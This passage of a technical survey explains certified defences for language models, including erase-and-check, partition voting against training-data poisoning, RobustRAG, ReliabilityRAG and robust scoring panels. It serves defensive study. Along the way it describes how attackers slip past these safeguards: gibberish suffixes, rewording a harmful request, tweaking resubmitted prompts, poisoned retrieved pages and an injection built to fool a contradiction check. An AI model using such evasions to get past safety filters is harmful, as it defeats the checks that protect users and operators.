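A larger α increases the number of attempts an attacker is likely to need. With α = 0.9 and ten copies, each attempt succeeds about 0.015% of the time, so the chance of at least one success is 1.5% over 100 attempts and 77% over 10,000. Ten thousand attempts is not many for an automated attack, since GCG makes about 256,000 queries to find one suffix. To keep the total risk over 100 attempts at 1%, an operator needs a failure rate of about 0.01% per attempt.

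The operator could instead limit the number of attempts, for instance by suspending accounts whose prompts keep producing refusals. The operator could also compute the random changes from the text of the prompt, so that resubmitting the same prompt produces the same copies and achieves nothing. The adversary can get around this by adding a space or changing a comma, which produces new copies and leaves the attack almost intact.

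## Erase-and-check: blocking when any one version is flagged

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check to defend against attackers who add text to a harmful request, such as the gibberish suffixes that GCG produces. The method deletes different sets of tokens from the prompt, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. This is a k-of-n vote with k = 1, so it can succeed even when a prompt corrupts every version but one, whereas SmoothLLM fails when a prompt corrupts most of its altered copies. Because the deletions are systematic rather than random, the guarantee needs no assumption about how fragile the attack is.

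### Three settings and the number of checks

The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add text, and on the largest number of tokens the method deletes, d.

In the *suffix* setting, the attacker adds text only at the end. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens, for a total of d + 1 checks.

In the *insertion* setting, the attacker adds one continuous block anywhere in the prompt, so the method has to try deleting every continuous block of up to d tokens. A prompt of n tokens has nd − d(d − 1)/2 such blocks. If the attacker can insert k separate blocks, the number of checks grows roughly as (nd)^k.

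In the *infusion* setting, the attacker scatters single tokens through the prompt. The method checks every version of the prompt with up to d tokens deleted, so the number of checks grows roughly as n^d. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack of this kind in 2023 and included the setting to show that the method could handle one.

For a prompt of 40 tokens, including whatever the attacker added, the counts are:

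| Setting | Checks for d = 6 | Checks for d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 7 | 21 |
| Insertion | 226 | 611 |
| Infusion | about 4.6 million | about 619 billion |

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof for the suffix setting takes four steps.

1. Take a harmful request P that the base filter flags when it sees P alone.
2. The attacker appends a suffix of l tokens, where l is at most d.
3. The method deletes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to d. When it has deleted exactly l tokens, what remains is P.
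4. The base filter flags P, so the method blocks the prompt.

The argument works for any suffix, however the attacker found it. It also works in the other two settings, because one of the deleted blocks or subsets is exactly the added text. If the base filter is random and flags P with some probability, the combined filter blocks the attacked prompt with at least that probability. So, averaged over a set of harmful requests, the detection rate under attack is at least the base filter's rate on the clean requests. Kumar and colleagues could therefore calculate the certified rate without running any attacks.

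The proof has a small gap in practice because it treats the prompt as a fixed list of tokens, while a real attacker submits text. If the tokenizer merges the last letters of the request with the first letters of the suffix, deleting tokens cannot restore the exact request. The base filter would then have to flag a near copy.

The guarantee depends on the any-flag rule. With d = 20 and a 20-token suffix, only one of the 21 versions is free of the attacker's text. Kumar and colleagues also analysed a majority vote over the same versions and showed that it can certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens, here ten. Even that would require the filter to flag the clean request and all ten of its truncations, which is unlikely because a fragment such as "Write a tutorial on how to" isn't harmful.

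### Measured detection, false alarms and running time

Kumar and colleagues tried two base filters. One was Llama 2, instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". The other was DistilBERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned as a classifier on harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and harmless prompts written by ChatGPT.

Llama 2 had a certified detection rate of 92% on 520 harmful requests, and DistilBERT had a rate of 100% on 120 requests held out from training. These rates are the same in every setting and for every d, because they are the base filter's accuracy on clean requests. The 100% is probably optimistic. A filter with a true miss rate of 2.5% would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 120. AdvBench also contains many near-duplicates, as Ji and colleagues point out, so the held-out requests probably resembled the training ones.

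In the suffix setting with d = 20, erase-and-check passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. In the insertion setting, DistilBERT passed 98.3% (all but two of 120) whether d was 10, 20 or 30, and took about 0.3 seconds per prompt on one A100 GPU. In the infusion setting, it passed 99.2% with d = 6, but its time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds at d = 2 to 4.59 seconds at d = 4 and 28.11 seconds at d = 6. Llama 2 was up to 40 times slower than DistilBERT in the insertion setting, and its accuracy on harmless prompts fell faster as d grew. Kumar and colleagues tested Llama 2 with at most 12 deleted tokens in the insertion setting and three in the infusion setting.

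These false-alarm rates are low partly because of how Kumar and colleagues set up the filters. They told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request was unclear, or too short and incomplete, and they trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of harmless prompts, labelled as safe. Both choices are sensible, since the guarantee depends only on the verdict for the complete harmful request. But the test prompts were also very short. The harmless ones averaged about 14 tokens, so a typical one was too short for 20 deletions. That would also explain why the running time for insertion hardly changed between d = 10 and d = 30. Longer prompts would need more checks and give the filter more chances to make a mistake.

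### What the any-flag rule costs

The formula for repeated attempts on SmoothLLM also gives the false-alarm rate of an any-flag rule. If m independent checks each raise a false alarm with probability p, the method blocks a harmless prompt with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. At p = 1%, this is 19% for the 21 checks in the suffix setting and 99.8% for the 611 checks in the table's insertion row. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each check's false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 2,100 harmless prompts in the suffix setting and 1 in 61,000 in the insertion setting. An operator can't fix this by requiring two flags, because only one version is sure to be the clean request, so an attack might raise only one flag.

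In practice, the checks are far from independent, because the same filter judges every version and neighbouring versions differ by only one token. If a harmless question about explosives sets off the filter, most of its shortened versions probably will too, while a question about supply and demand may not set it off in any version. If each version has a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of harmless prompts blocked could range from 1%, if the same prompts trigger every check, to 21%, if no prompt triggers more than one.

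The evidence puts real filters near the bottom of that range. Ji and colleagues measured false alarms for a single check by the model itself and for erase-and-check with 20 shortened versions. On a set of prompts with precise instructions, the rate rose from 2.2% to 3.1% with GPT-3.5 and from 20.7% to 25.2% with Llama 2. If the 20 checks had been independent, each with the single-check rate, the rates would have been about 36% and 99%. The 20 checks raised about as many false alarms as one and a half independent ones. Correlation may not be the only reason, since the filter may also be less likely to flag a fragment than a whole prompt. The guarantee still holds in either case because it requires only one correct verdict.

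In the same study, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the precise instructions fell from 60.8% to 48.1% with erase-and-check, more than these false alarms can explain. Blocking 3.1% of prompts can lower accuracy by at most 3.1 points, so something else in the test must account for the rest of the drop.

Some false alarms follow from the guarantee and would occur even with a perfect base filter. If the filter flags "How do I make a bomb", erase-and-check must also block "How do I make a bomb shelter", because deleting the last word leaves the flagged request. The certificate covers every suffix, including those that make the request harmless. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) likewise warn that certificates for added text can mislead, because a short suffix may change what a request means.

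The certificate also doesn't cover attacks that make the filter block a harmless prompt. Kumar and colleagues thought such attacks made little sense because users are unlikely to want their own prompts rejected, but an attacker may be able to add text to someone else's prompt. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes denial-of-service attacks that exploit false positives in this way to block legitimate users. Under an any-flag rule, the attacker needs to get only one version flagged.

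### Tampering outside the guarantee

The guarantee does not cover suffixes longer than d tokens. In the suffix setting, it also does not cover text placed before the request, because deleting tokens from the end never removes that text. The operator can cover longer suffixes at one extra check per token, but covering more positions requires settings with many more checks.

A more serious omission is rewording, because the proof assumes that the original request appears intact in the prompt. If the attacker rewrites the request as a role-play scene, the rewritten text replaces P, and the certificate guarantees only the base filter's performance on that text. If the filter misses it, deleting tokens may not help. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested fluent attacks of this kind on six open-weight models and found that they succeeded about as often with erase-and-check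 as without it, regardless of how much text the method deleted. However, four of the six models refused all of these prompts without any defence, so the average success rate had little room to fall.

Ji and colleagues got better results against PAIR, which also relies on meaning. On Vicuna, PAIR prompts written for the undefended model succeeded 100% of the time with no defence, 30% with a single check and 10% with erase-and-check. Deleting the end of a prompt may sometimes remove the framing that hid its purpose. When PAIR could refine its prompts against the defended model, it succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 76% against the undefended model.

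Later work has extended certificates to changes in the request itself, but only small ones. In one version of the method Chen and colleagues study, a detector judges many copies of the prompt, and in each copy, each token has a 10% chance of being hidden. The method blocks the prompt if the detector flags at least about 46 copies in a million. If an attacker replaces two tokens, about 1% of the copies hide both and so look exactly like copies of the original request. If the detector flags clearly more than 99% of the original's copies, it must therefore also flag some copies of the altered prompt. With GPT-4o as the detector, the certificate covered two replaced tokens on average.

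That figure leaves little room for improvement, because Chen and colleagues estimate that removing about three tokens makes the average request in their test harmless. The certificate also relies on a very low threshold, close to blocking a request when any one copy is flagged. When they raised the threshold to 10% of copies, the average number of certified tokens fell to zero in the configurations they examined.

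### Faster variants without the certificate

Kumar and colleagues also proposed three methods that need less computation, and tested them with DistilBERT against GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens. RandEC checks the full prompt and a random sample of the shortened versions. With 30% of the versions, it caught more than 90% of attacks in under 0.03 seconds per prompt. Only one version of each attacked prompt is the clean request, and a 30% sample usually misses it, so the filter must often have flagged other versions too, probably because the suffixes stopped working without some of their tokens.

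Kumar and colleagues optimized their suffixes only to fool the classifier on the full prompt. An attacker who knew about RandEC could try to find a 20-token suffix that also fooled the classifier on every version that kept some of the added text. If that worked, RandEC would catch the attack only when its sample included the clean request, which happens 30% of the time, and the other 70% of attempts would succeed.

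The other two variants search for the tokens to delete. GradEC uses the classifier's gradients to choose them, and caught 76% of attacks after 100 rounds of optimization. GreedyEC repeatedly deletes whichever token's removal most increases the classifier's "harmful" score. With nine rounds it caught more than 94% of attacks in under 0.06 seconds, while blocking fewer than 4% of harmless prompts. (A later defence, *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025), also looks for the added text, and strips it out or warns about it before the prompt reaches the model.)

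For suffixes, there is little reason to give up the certified guarantee by using GreedyEC. Nine rounds of GreedyEC on a 40-token prompt take more than 300 checks, while the full suffix method with d = 20 takes 21. GreedyEC is more useful when the added tokens could be anywhere, because the number of checks it needs doesn't depend on their position, while the certified method quickly needs too many to be practical. GreedyEC's detection rate in that setting is unknown, because Kumar and colleagues tested it only on suffixes.

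## Votes over separate parts of the data: partition defences and RobustRAG

SmoothLLM and erase-and-check take all their votes from one prompt, so whoever writes the prompt can influence nearly every vote. When the evidence comes in separate pieces, such as training examples or retrieved web pages, a designer can let each piece influence only one vote. An attacker can then corrupt at most one vote for each piece they tamper with.

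### Deep Partition Aggregation and the vote gap

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) used this idea against *data poisoning*, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data. The method has three steps.

1. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns each training example into a number, assigns every example to one of k parts.
2. The designer trains a separate model on each part.
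3. The models vote on each new item, and the most common answer wins.

The hash depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example never moves another to a different part. Levine and Feizi also fix the random seeds and the order of the examples, so training on an unchanged part always produces the same model. Adding or removing one example therefore changes at most one vote. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the new version may go in a different part from the old one.

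Suppose a safety filter consists of 50 classifiers trained this way, and 35 vote to block a prompt while 15 vote to pass it. The gap is 20. Corrupting one part can turn a "block" into a "pass", which lowers the first count by one and raises the second by one, so it closes the gap by 2. After nine corrupted parts, the vote is 26 to 24 and the filter still blocks. After ten, it is 25 to 25 and the tie rule decides. In general, m corrupted parts cannot change a result with gap g if

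2m < g.

The k-of-n formula for a majority vote also gives ten, once the 15 voters that miss the harmful prompt are subtracted. But the operator can see the gap in votes, which already includes the classifiers' ordinary mistakes, and so doesn't have to estimate how often they err or whether they err together. An operator who sees a 35 to 15 vote and believes that at most nine parts are corrupt also knows that clean training data would have led to the same decision.

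Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The last column shows how many added or removed training examples the method could withstand while guaranteeing correct answers on half of the test images.

| Data set | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
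| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

More parts allow a larger gap, but each model has fewer examples to learn from. With more than 50 parts on CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy outweighed the gain.

The breakdown point is much lower when counted in examples than in parts. Ten parts out of 50 is a fifth of the votes, but an attacker can reach ten parts with ten images, or 0.02% of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. The certificate assumes that one bad image among about a thousand gives the attacker full control of a model's vote. That is rarely true, so real attacks probably need many more images, but we can't tell how many from the certificate.

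Every model can train on data that the attacker can't change without reducing the number of changes the vote can withstand. A second version of the method defends against an attacker who can change labels but not images. Each model learns from all the images without their labels, and then from the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, this version withstood 392 changed labels and was 89.0% accurate.

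Partitioning may be close to the best available approach. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any learning method can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation comes within a constant factor of that limit when its models learn from as few examples as possible. Text generation is harder to protect because every token needs its own vote. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) splits human preference data into 20 parts, trains a language model on each, and has the models vote on every token. The certificate covered 20 to 26 tokens against the smallest amount of poisoning tested, and fewer against larger amounts.

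### What overlap costs

If each piece of data reaches r votes instead of one, m corrupted pieces can corrupt up to rm votes, and the condition for safety becomes

2rm < g.

For the 35 to 15 vote, the number of corrupted pieces the filter tolerates falls by about a factor of r, from nine to four when r is 2, three when r is 3, and one when r is 5.

This assumes that the number of votes stays the same. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) let the parts overlap but trained more models. In one CIFAR-10 test, each example went to 32 models out of 1,600 instead of one out of 50, so it could still affect a fiftieth of the votes, and each model had as much data as before.

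The share of test images with a guaranteed correct answer after ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, but this required training 32 times as many models. The certificate improves because some of the 32 models already vote for the wrong class, and corrupting those does not help the attacker. The tolerance therefore depends on the share of the votes that each piece reaches, and overlap is harmful only when it increases that share.

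### RobustRAG: one retrieved document per vote

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a system searches for documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. An attacker can plant a document that contains false statements or a *prompt injection* (instructions hidden in text that the model will read). An ordinary RAG system puts all the documents into one prompt, so a single bad document can control the answer.

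RobustRAG (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*) has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a simple vote. The arithmetic differs slightly from the poisoning case, because an attacker who gets a page into the top ten search results also pushes out the page in tenth place. The certificate therefore drops one of the lowest-ranked pages for each injected page, and requires the vote gap between the top two answers among the remaining pages to exceed the number of injected pages.

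Suppose that seven of ten pages support the right answer and three support a wrong one. If the three wrong pages rank lowest, the vote tolerates up to four injected pages, because four would push out the three wrong pages and one right page, leaving the right answer ahead by six to four. If the three wrong pages rank highest, the vote tolerates only one injected page, because two would push out two right pages and produce a tie at five each.

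Free-text answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two rules for such answers. The *keyword rule* works as follows.

1. The model answers the question from each document alone, or replies "I don't know".
2. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer doesn't raise its count.
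3. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold. The threshold is a fixed number β or a fraction α of the answers other than "I don't know", whichever is lower.
4. The model answers the question again using only those keywords, without seeing the documents.

For short answers, α is 0.2 and β is 3, so a keyword needs two mentions when all ten documents produce an answer. One malicious document can't get the word "Fuji" accepted by itself, but it can supply the second mention of any word that appears in one honest answer. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues list every keyword the attacker could add this way, run the last step on every combination, and record the worst answer.

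This reasoning fails if the threshold is no higher than the number of malicious answers, because the attacker can then insert any word. With the settings above, one malicious document can do this when five or fewer documents produce an answer. The published procedure doesn't check for this case, so if the software doesn't either, the certified figures for the keyword rule are somewhat too high.

The *decoding rule* builds the answer one token at a time. For each document, the model gives every possible next token a probability between 0 and 1, and RobustRAG adds up each token's probabilities across the documents. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a set amount η, RobustRAG uses the token with the highest total. Otherwise it uses the token that the model would choose with no documents.

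A malicious document can close the lead by at most 1. If the honest documents give a lead of L and there are m malicious ones, there are four cases:

- If L is above η + m, the leading token always wins.
- If L is at most η − m, the model always uses the token it would choose without documents.
- If L is between these limits and above the absolute difference between η and m, the attacker can choose which of those two tokens appears.
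- Otherwise, the attacker may be able to insert any token, and the certificate fails.

The certification follows every branch the attacker could force and takes the worst complete answer. A larger η makes the fourth case rarer, but the model relies more on what it learned in training.

### Certified and measured results

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten pages from Google Search for each question, one of them malicious, and 100 questions from each data set. RealtimeQA contains questions about recent news and Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google. The results for Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, were:

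| Task and rule | Accuracy with no attack | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, vote | 81% | 71% | not reported |
| RealtimeQA, keyword rule | 71% | 38% | 72% |
| RealtimeQA, decoding rule | 62% | 37% | 57% |
| Natural Questions, keyword rule | 61% | 26% | 62% |
| Natural Questions, decoding rule | 62% | 29% | 65% |

Without a defence, the prompt injection reduced the model's accuracy on RealtimeQA from 69% to 5%. With RobustRAG, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer on at most 15% of questions.

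The certified figures are much lower than the measured ones in the last column because they cover every document an attacker could write, while the measured ones cover only one kind of attack. Accuracy against the best possible attack lies between the two. With only 100 questions, each figure has a margin of error of up to about ten points.

Certified accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was above 50% with three malicious pages out of ten, but robustness fell to zero with five, as expected from the breakdown point of a vote. An attacker who can rewrite any existing page is stronger than one who can only push out the lowest-ranked page. Certified accuracy on RealtimeQA against one rewritten page was 28% with the keyword rule and 23% with the decoding rule.

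RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an ordinary RAG system. Ten separate calls take less time than one might expect because each prompt is short. The certification can only be used to evaluate the system on test questions. It requires the correct answer and a set of honest documents, so an operator can't use it to check whether a particular live answer is safe.

### Answers that need several documents

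A vote over single documents works only if single documents can answer the question. If a user asks which of two directors is older, and each birth date is on a different page, the vote from every uncorrupted document may be "I don't know". Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that don't require combining documents. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) object in *RAGPart & RAGMask* that RobustRAG needs many retrieved documents that can each answer the question alone, which they consider rare in practice.

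This affects security as well as accuracy. If seven of ten documents are clean but four of those produce no answer, the other three can't outvote the three malicious documents. The breakdown point is therefore half of the documents that produce an answer, which may be far fewer than half of those retrieved. In a fact-checking test, *ADMIT* (2025) found that voting on single passages raised an attack's success rate by 21.3 percentage points on average, possibly because clean passages were often inconclusive by themselves.

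RobustRAG can give each vote more context by grouping neighbouring documents. Groups of three eliminated a seven-point accuracy loss that the decoding rule had caused on RealtimeQA. But ten documents make only four such groups, and four votes can tolerate only one corrupted group.

Another option is to use every possible combination of documents. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, do this and require more than half of the combinations to be free of malicious text. A majority vote over copies with hidden tokens has to meet the same condition, with tokens in place of documents. For ten documents, it gives these limits:

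| Documents per combination | Combinations | Share that each document reaches | Malicious documents tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 4 |
| 2 | 45 | 20% | 2 |
| 3 | 120 | 30% | 1 |
| 4 | 210 | 40% | 1 |

Separate groups of two documents tolerate two corrupted documents, and separate groups of three tolerate one, the same as overlapping groups but with far fewer combinations. Tolerance falls because each vote depends on more documents, whether or not the groups overlap.

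PRA-RAG selects one combination of documents to give the model, rather than taking a vote on answers. It represents each combination as a point, finds the smallest ball that contains more than half of the points, and selects the combination at the ball's centre. The certificate limits how far the centre can move, but doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same. On MS MARCO, a set of real search queries, PRA-RAG achieved 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate with 20% of the documents poisoned. Tan and colleagues designed it to defend against false statements rather than prompt injections.

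*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the answers from individual documents only to decide which documents to trust. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. ReliabilityRAG then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie, and gives that set to the language model. The final answer can therefore combine information from several documents.

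ReliabilityRAG helped most with long answers. When GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies from ten documents, ReliabilityRAG scored 80.1 out of 100 with no attack and 79 with a prompt injection in the lowest-ranked document. RobustRAG's keyword rule scored about 61 in both cases, and the undefended system fell from 81 to 9.8.

ReliabilityRAG tolerates any minority of malicious documents if its contradiction checker is perfect. If the checker makes errors, the guarantee holds only when there are many documents, at most a fifth of them are malicious, and the error rate is low enough. With two malicious documents out of ten, the chance that the checker wrongly finds a contradiction between two honest answers must be below about 6%, and this limit gets stricter as the number of documents grows. The checker that Shen and colleagues used was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on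 a deliberately difficult one, so it may not meet the limit.

A prompt injection could also get around the check by telling the model to answer honestly when it sees one document and to follow the attacker when it sees several. A document containing this injection would contradict nothing in the first stage and could control the answer in the second. RobustRAG avoids this problem because the model never reads two groups of documents together.

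### How many parts an adversary can reach

All of these certificates take the number of corrupted parts as given. Xiang and colleagues argue that this number will be small in web search, because it is difficult to get several malicious pages into the top results. That may be reasonable for a popular query, but it is less reasonable for an obscure query with few competing pages, or for a company's internal documents if many people can edit them.

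Some documents may also affect more votes than others. For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random pairs of documents, and higher-ranked documents are more likely to be drawn. Shen and colleagues found that it still performed fairly well when an attacker controlled the lowest-ranked 20 of 50 documents (40%). Under the default weights, those 20 documents appear in only about 7% of the pairs, while the four highest-ranked appear in about 57%. An attacker who controlled those four, or 8% of the list, would therefore usually corrupt a majority of the pairs.

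Copies are another problem, since a false claim on one website can reappear on five others and get six votes. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, address this for AI agents that take actions such as paying invoices. For each important field of an action, such as an account number, their certificate gives the smallest number of original sources an attacker would have to corrupt to control the evidence for that field. Republished copies don't add to this number. If all the evidence for a field comes from one source, the agent needs confirmation from a trusted source before it can act.

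## Scoring panels with injected failures: the RoPoLL experiments

Every judge on a panel reads the whole prompt or response, so each corrupted input to the aggregation rule is one judge's score. Even without an attacker, a judge may return text that the software can't read, give everything top marks, or refuse to score a harmful text. *RoPoLL*, published in June 2026 by Anish Acharya, Kris Pan and Brian Verkhovsky of Amazon Web Services, examines how much such failures distort a panel's combined score and how much a different aggregation rule helps.

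### PoLL and its two ways of combining scores

RoPoLL is a modified version of PoLL, short for "panel of LLM evaluators". In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing one large judge with several smaller ones from different companies. They compared a panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, measuring agreement with human markers by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement. On three sets of factual questions, the panel scored 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, and GPT-4 scored 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83. The panel also cost seven to eight times less to run.

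The panel was only slightly better than its best member, Haiku, which scored 0.75, 0.89 and 0.87 alone. GPT-4's score on the first set also rose from 0.63 to 0.73 when its prompt told it not to overthink. The evidence that a panel reduces favouritism was clearer. When judging chatbots, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters ranked it fourth.

PoLL took a majority vote when judges marked answers right or wrong. When they scored answers from 1 to 5, it took the mean, because three judges often gave no clear majority. Acharya and colleagues describe PoLL as using only the mean, so their criticism applies only to the mean.

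The mean is still a common choice. *Verdict* (2025), a software library for building automated judges, uses it in its example panel. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) predicts how reliable each judge will be on a given item, selects the most reliable ones and takes a weighted average. This helps if the predictions are right, but a judge with half the weight can move the result by up to half the scale.

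### The geometric median and the Weiszfeld iteration

RoPoLL replaces the mean with the geometric median. Suppose each judge scores a response on d attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness. Each judge's scores are then a point in d-dimensional space, and the geometric median of the points y₁ to y_N is the point z that minimizes

|z − y₁| + |z − y₂| + … + |z − y_N|,

where the bars mean straight-line distance. The mean minimizes the sum of the squared distances, which gives distant points much more influence. With a single attribute, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

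There is no simple formula for the geometric median when d is 2 or more. RoPoLL finds it with the Weiszfeld iteration, a method from 1937:

1. Start at the mean of the judges' points.
2. Measure the distance from the current point to each judge's point.
3. Give each judge a weight of 1 divided by that distance, with a small minimum distance to avoid dividing by zero.
4. Move to the weighted average of the judges' points.
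5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the point barely moves.

For example, suppose two honest judges score a response (2, 3) and (3, 2) on a scale from 0 to 5, and a third judge, who gives everything top marks, scores it (5, 5). The mean is (3.33, 3.33). The third judge's score is 2.36 away from the mean and the other two are 1.37 away, so the third gets less weight and the next point is (3.06, 3.06). Further steps give (2.91, 2.91) and (2.83, 2.83), and eventually converge to the geometric median, (2.79, 2.79). If the third judge had instead returned (500, 500), the mean would be (168.33, 168.33), but the geometric median would still be (2.79, 2.79). The calculation takes microseconds, while a call to a judge takes seconds.

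### The error bound

Distant scores have limited influence on the geometric median because each judge pulls on it with the same force, however far away the judge's point is. *RoPoLL* uses a result by Stanislav Minsker to bound this influence. Suppose at least a fraction 1 − a of the judges' points lie within distance r of the true score, and let Δ be the distance from the geometric median to the true score.

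1. At the geometric median, the pulls from all the judges cancel out.
2. If Δ is greater than r, the points near the true score all lie in roughly the same direction. Each pulls towards the true score with at least √(1 − r²/Δ²) of its force.
3. The other judges can pull in exactly the opposite direction, but their share of the total force is at most a.
4. The pulls can only cancel if (1 − a)√(1 − r²/Δ²) is no greater than a.

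Rearranging the last condition gives

Δ ≤ r × (1 − a)/√(1 − 2a).

The multiplier is 1 when a is 0, 1.11 when a is 0.3, 1.34 when a is 0.4 and 3.61 when a is 0.49. With one corrupted judge out of three, it is 1.15. It grows without limit as a approaches the breakdown point of 1/2. The bound holds wherever the corrupted scores are, but it is useful only if r is small, which requires the honest judges to be close to the truth.

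Acharya and colleagues then estimate r from σ, a measure of the noise in honest scores, to get a bound that holds with a stated probability. For N judges, that probability is at least

1 − e^(−Nβ²/2),

where β is a safety allowance that must be less than 1/2 − a. This guarantees very little for the panels of three that they tested. At 30% corruption, β has to be below 0.2, so the guaranteed probability is below 6%. With β = 0.1, a guarantee of 95% would take about 600 judges.

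The probability bound also assumes that honest judges are right on average. In the study's data, Claude models gave truthfulness scores 0.5 to 0.8 points too low on a five-point scale, and several small models gave scores that were too high by similar amounts.

The version of the *RoPoLL* abstract at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 says that the error shrinks in proportion to σ√(d/N), so enough judges would make it negligible. The full paper withdraws this claim. Under corruption, the error levels off at a floor, however many judges are added.

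A lower bound in the full paper shows that every aggregation rule has such a floor. If two possible true scores are close enough that honest judges would give similar scores in both cases, an adversary can add corrupted scores to each case so that both sets follow exactly the same distribution. No rule can then identify the true score, even with unlimited judges. Oja's argument for the limit at one half works the same way. The floor is proportional to σa/(1 − a), so it is low when honest judges are precise and corruption is rare. The guarantee for the geometric median is weaker than this by a factor that grows with the number of attributes. Acharya and colleagues say that their upper and lower bounds match on the effect of ordinary noise, but that was true only of the withdrawn version.

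### The corruption experiments

Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 open-weight judges with between 4 billion and 675 billion parameters. They used three data sets:

- HelpSteer 2 has human ratings of responses on five attributes, from 0 to 4. The test used 1,000 responses.
- UltraFeedback has ratings on four attributes, from 1 to 5. The test used 1,000 responses. The reference ratings come from GPT-4, so an "error" here is a disagreement with GPT-4.
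- HelpSteer 3 has human preferences between two responses, expressed as one number from −4 to 4. The description of the experiment gives 2,017 samples, but the data summary shows that the evaluation used only 100.

They formed four panels of three judges, with totals of 21 to 89 billion parameters per panel. They then corrupted each judge's scores on each item at random, at rates from 0 to 50%, in one of four ways:

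- *Zeros* replaces every score with 0, which is what the software records when it can't read a judge's output.
- *Inverted* replaces each score with the mirror image of the reference score, so that a 3 becomes a 1 on a scale from 0 to 4.
- *Random extremes* replaces each score with either the lowest or the highest possible one, at random.
- *Heavy-tailed* adds 10 to the reference score, plus noise from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces enormous values.

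The study measures accuracy by root-mean-square error (RMSE), which gives extra weight to large errors. The main results were:

| Corruption | Panel and data | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed, 40% | 89 billion parameters, HelpSteer 2 | 4,951 | 9.2 |
| Random extremes, 30% | 38 billion parameters, HelpSteer 2 | 1.45 | 1.18 |
| Zeros or inverted, up to 50% | 89 billion parameters, all data sets | within 0.3 of the geometric median | within 0.3 of the mean |
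| None | all panels and data sets | slightly lower error | error up to 6.4% higher, typically 0.9% |

The panel with 38 billion parameters also beat Mistral-Large-3, the largest single judge, which had an error of 1.55 with the same 30% of random extremes. This is a weak test of the geometric median, because a single judge has no other judges to offset its corrupted scores. The panel's plain mean also beat Mistral-Large-3.

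As a control, Acharya and colleagues replaced judges' scores with the reference score plus unbiased noise. The mean was slightly better than the geometric median, as expected, because averaging cancels out unbiased errors. All three rules became more accurate as they injected more noise, so the injected scores must have been more accurate than the judges' real ones. The control confirms that the geometric median helps only against biased failures, but it provides little evidence of how often real judges fail that way.

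The results on clean data are more informative about real judges. The geometric median was less accurate than the mean in every combination of panel and data set, though usually only slightly. Acharya and colleagues removed unreadable outputs from this test, so it leaves out one common kind of failure. They call a large test on naturally occurring failures the most important next step.

### Scores outside the rating scale

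Errors of 4,951 and 9.2 are both impossible on a scale from 0 to 4. A panel that ignored the response and always answered 2 would have had a smaller error than either rule. With the study's settings, more than 90% of the heavy-tailed scores fall outside the scale. *Clipping* the scores, by changing any above 4 to 4 and any below 0 to 0, would remove the largest gaps between the two rules.

The reported ratio of about 540 also depends partly on chance. The Cauchy distribution has no finite variance, so a few extreme draws determine most of the mean's RMSE, and rerunning the experiment with different random numbers could give a very different ratio.

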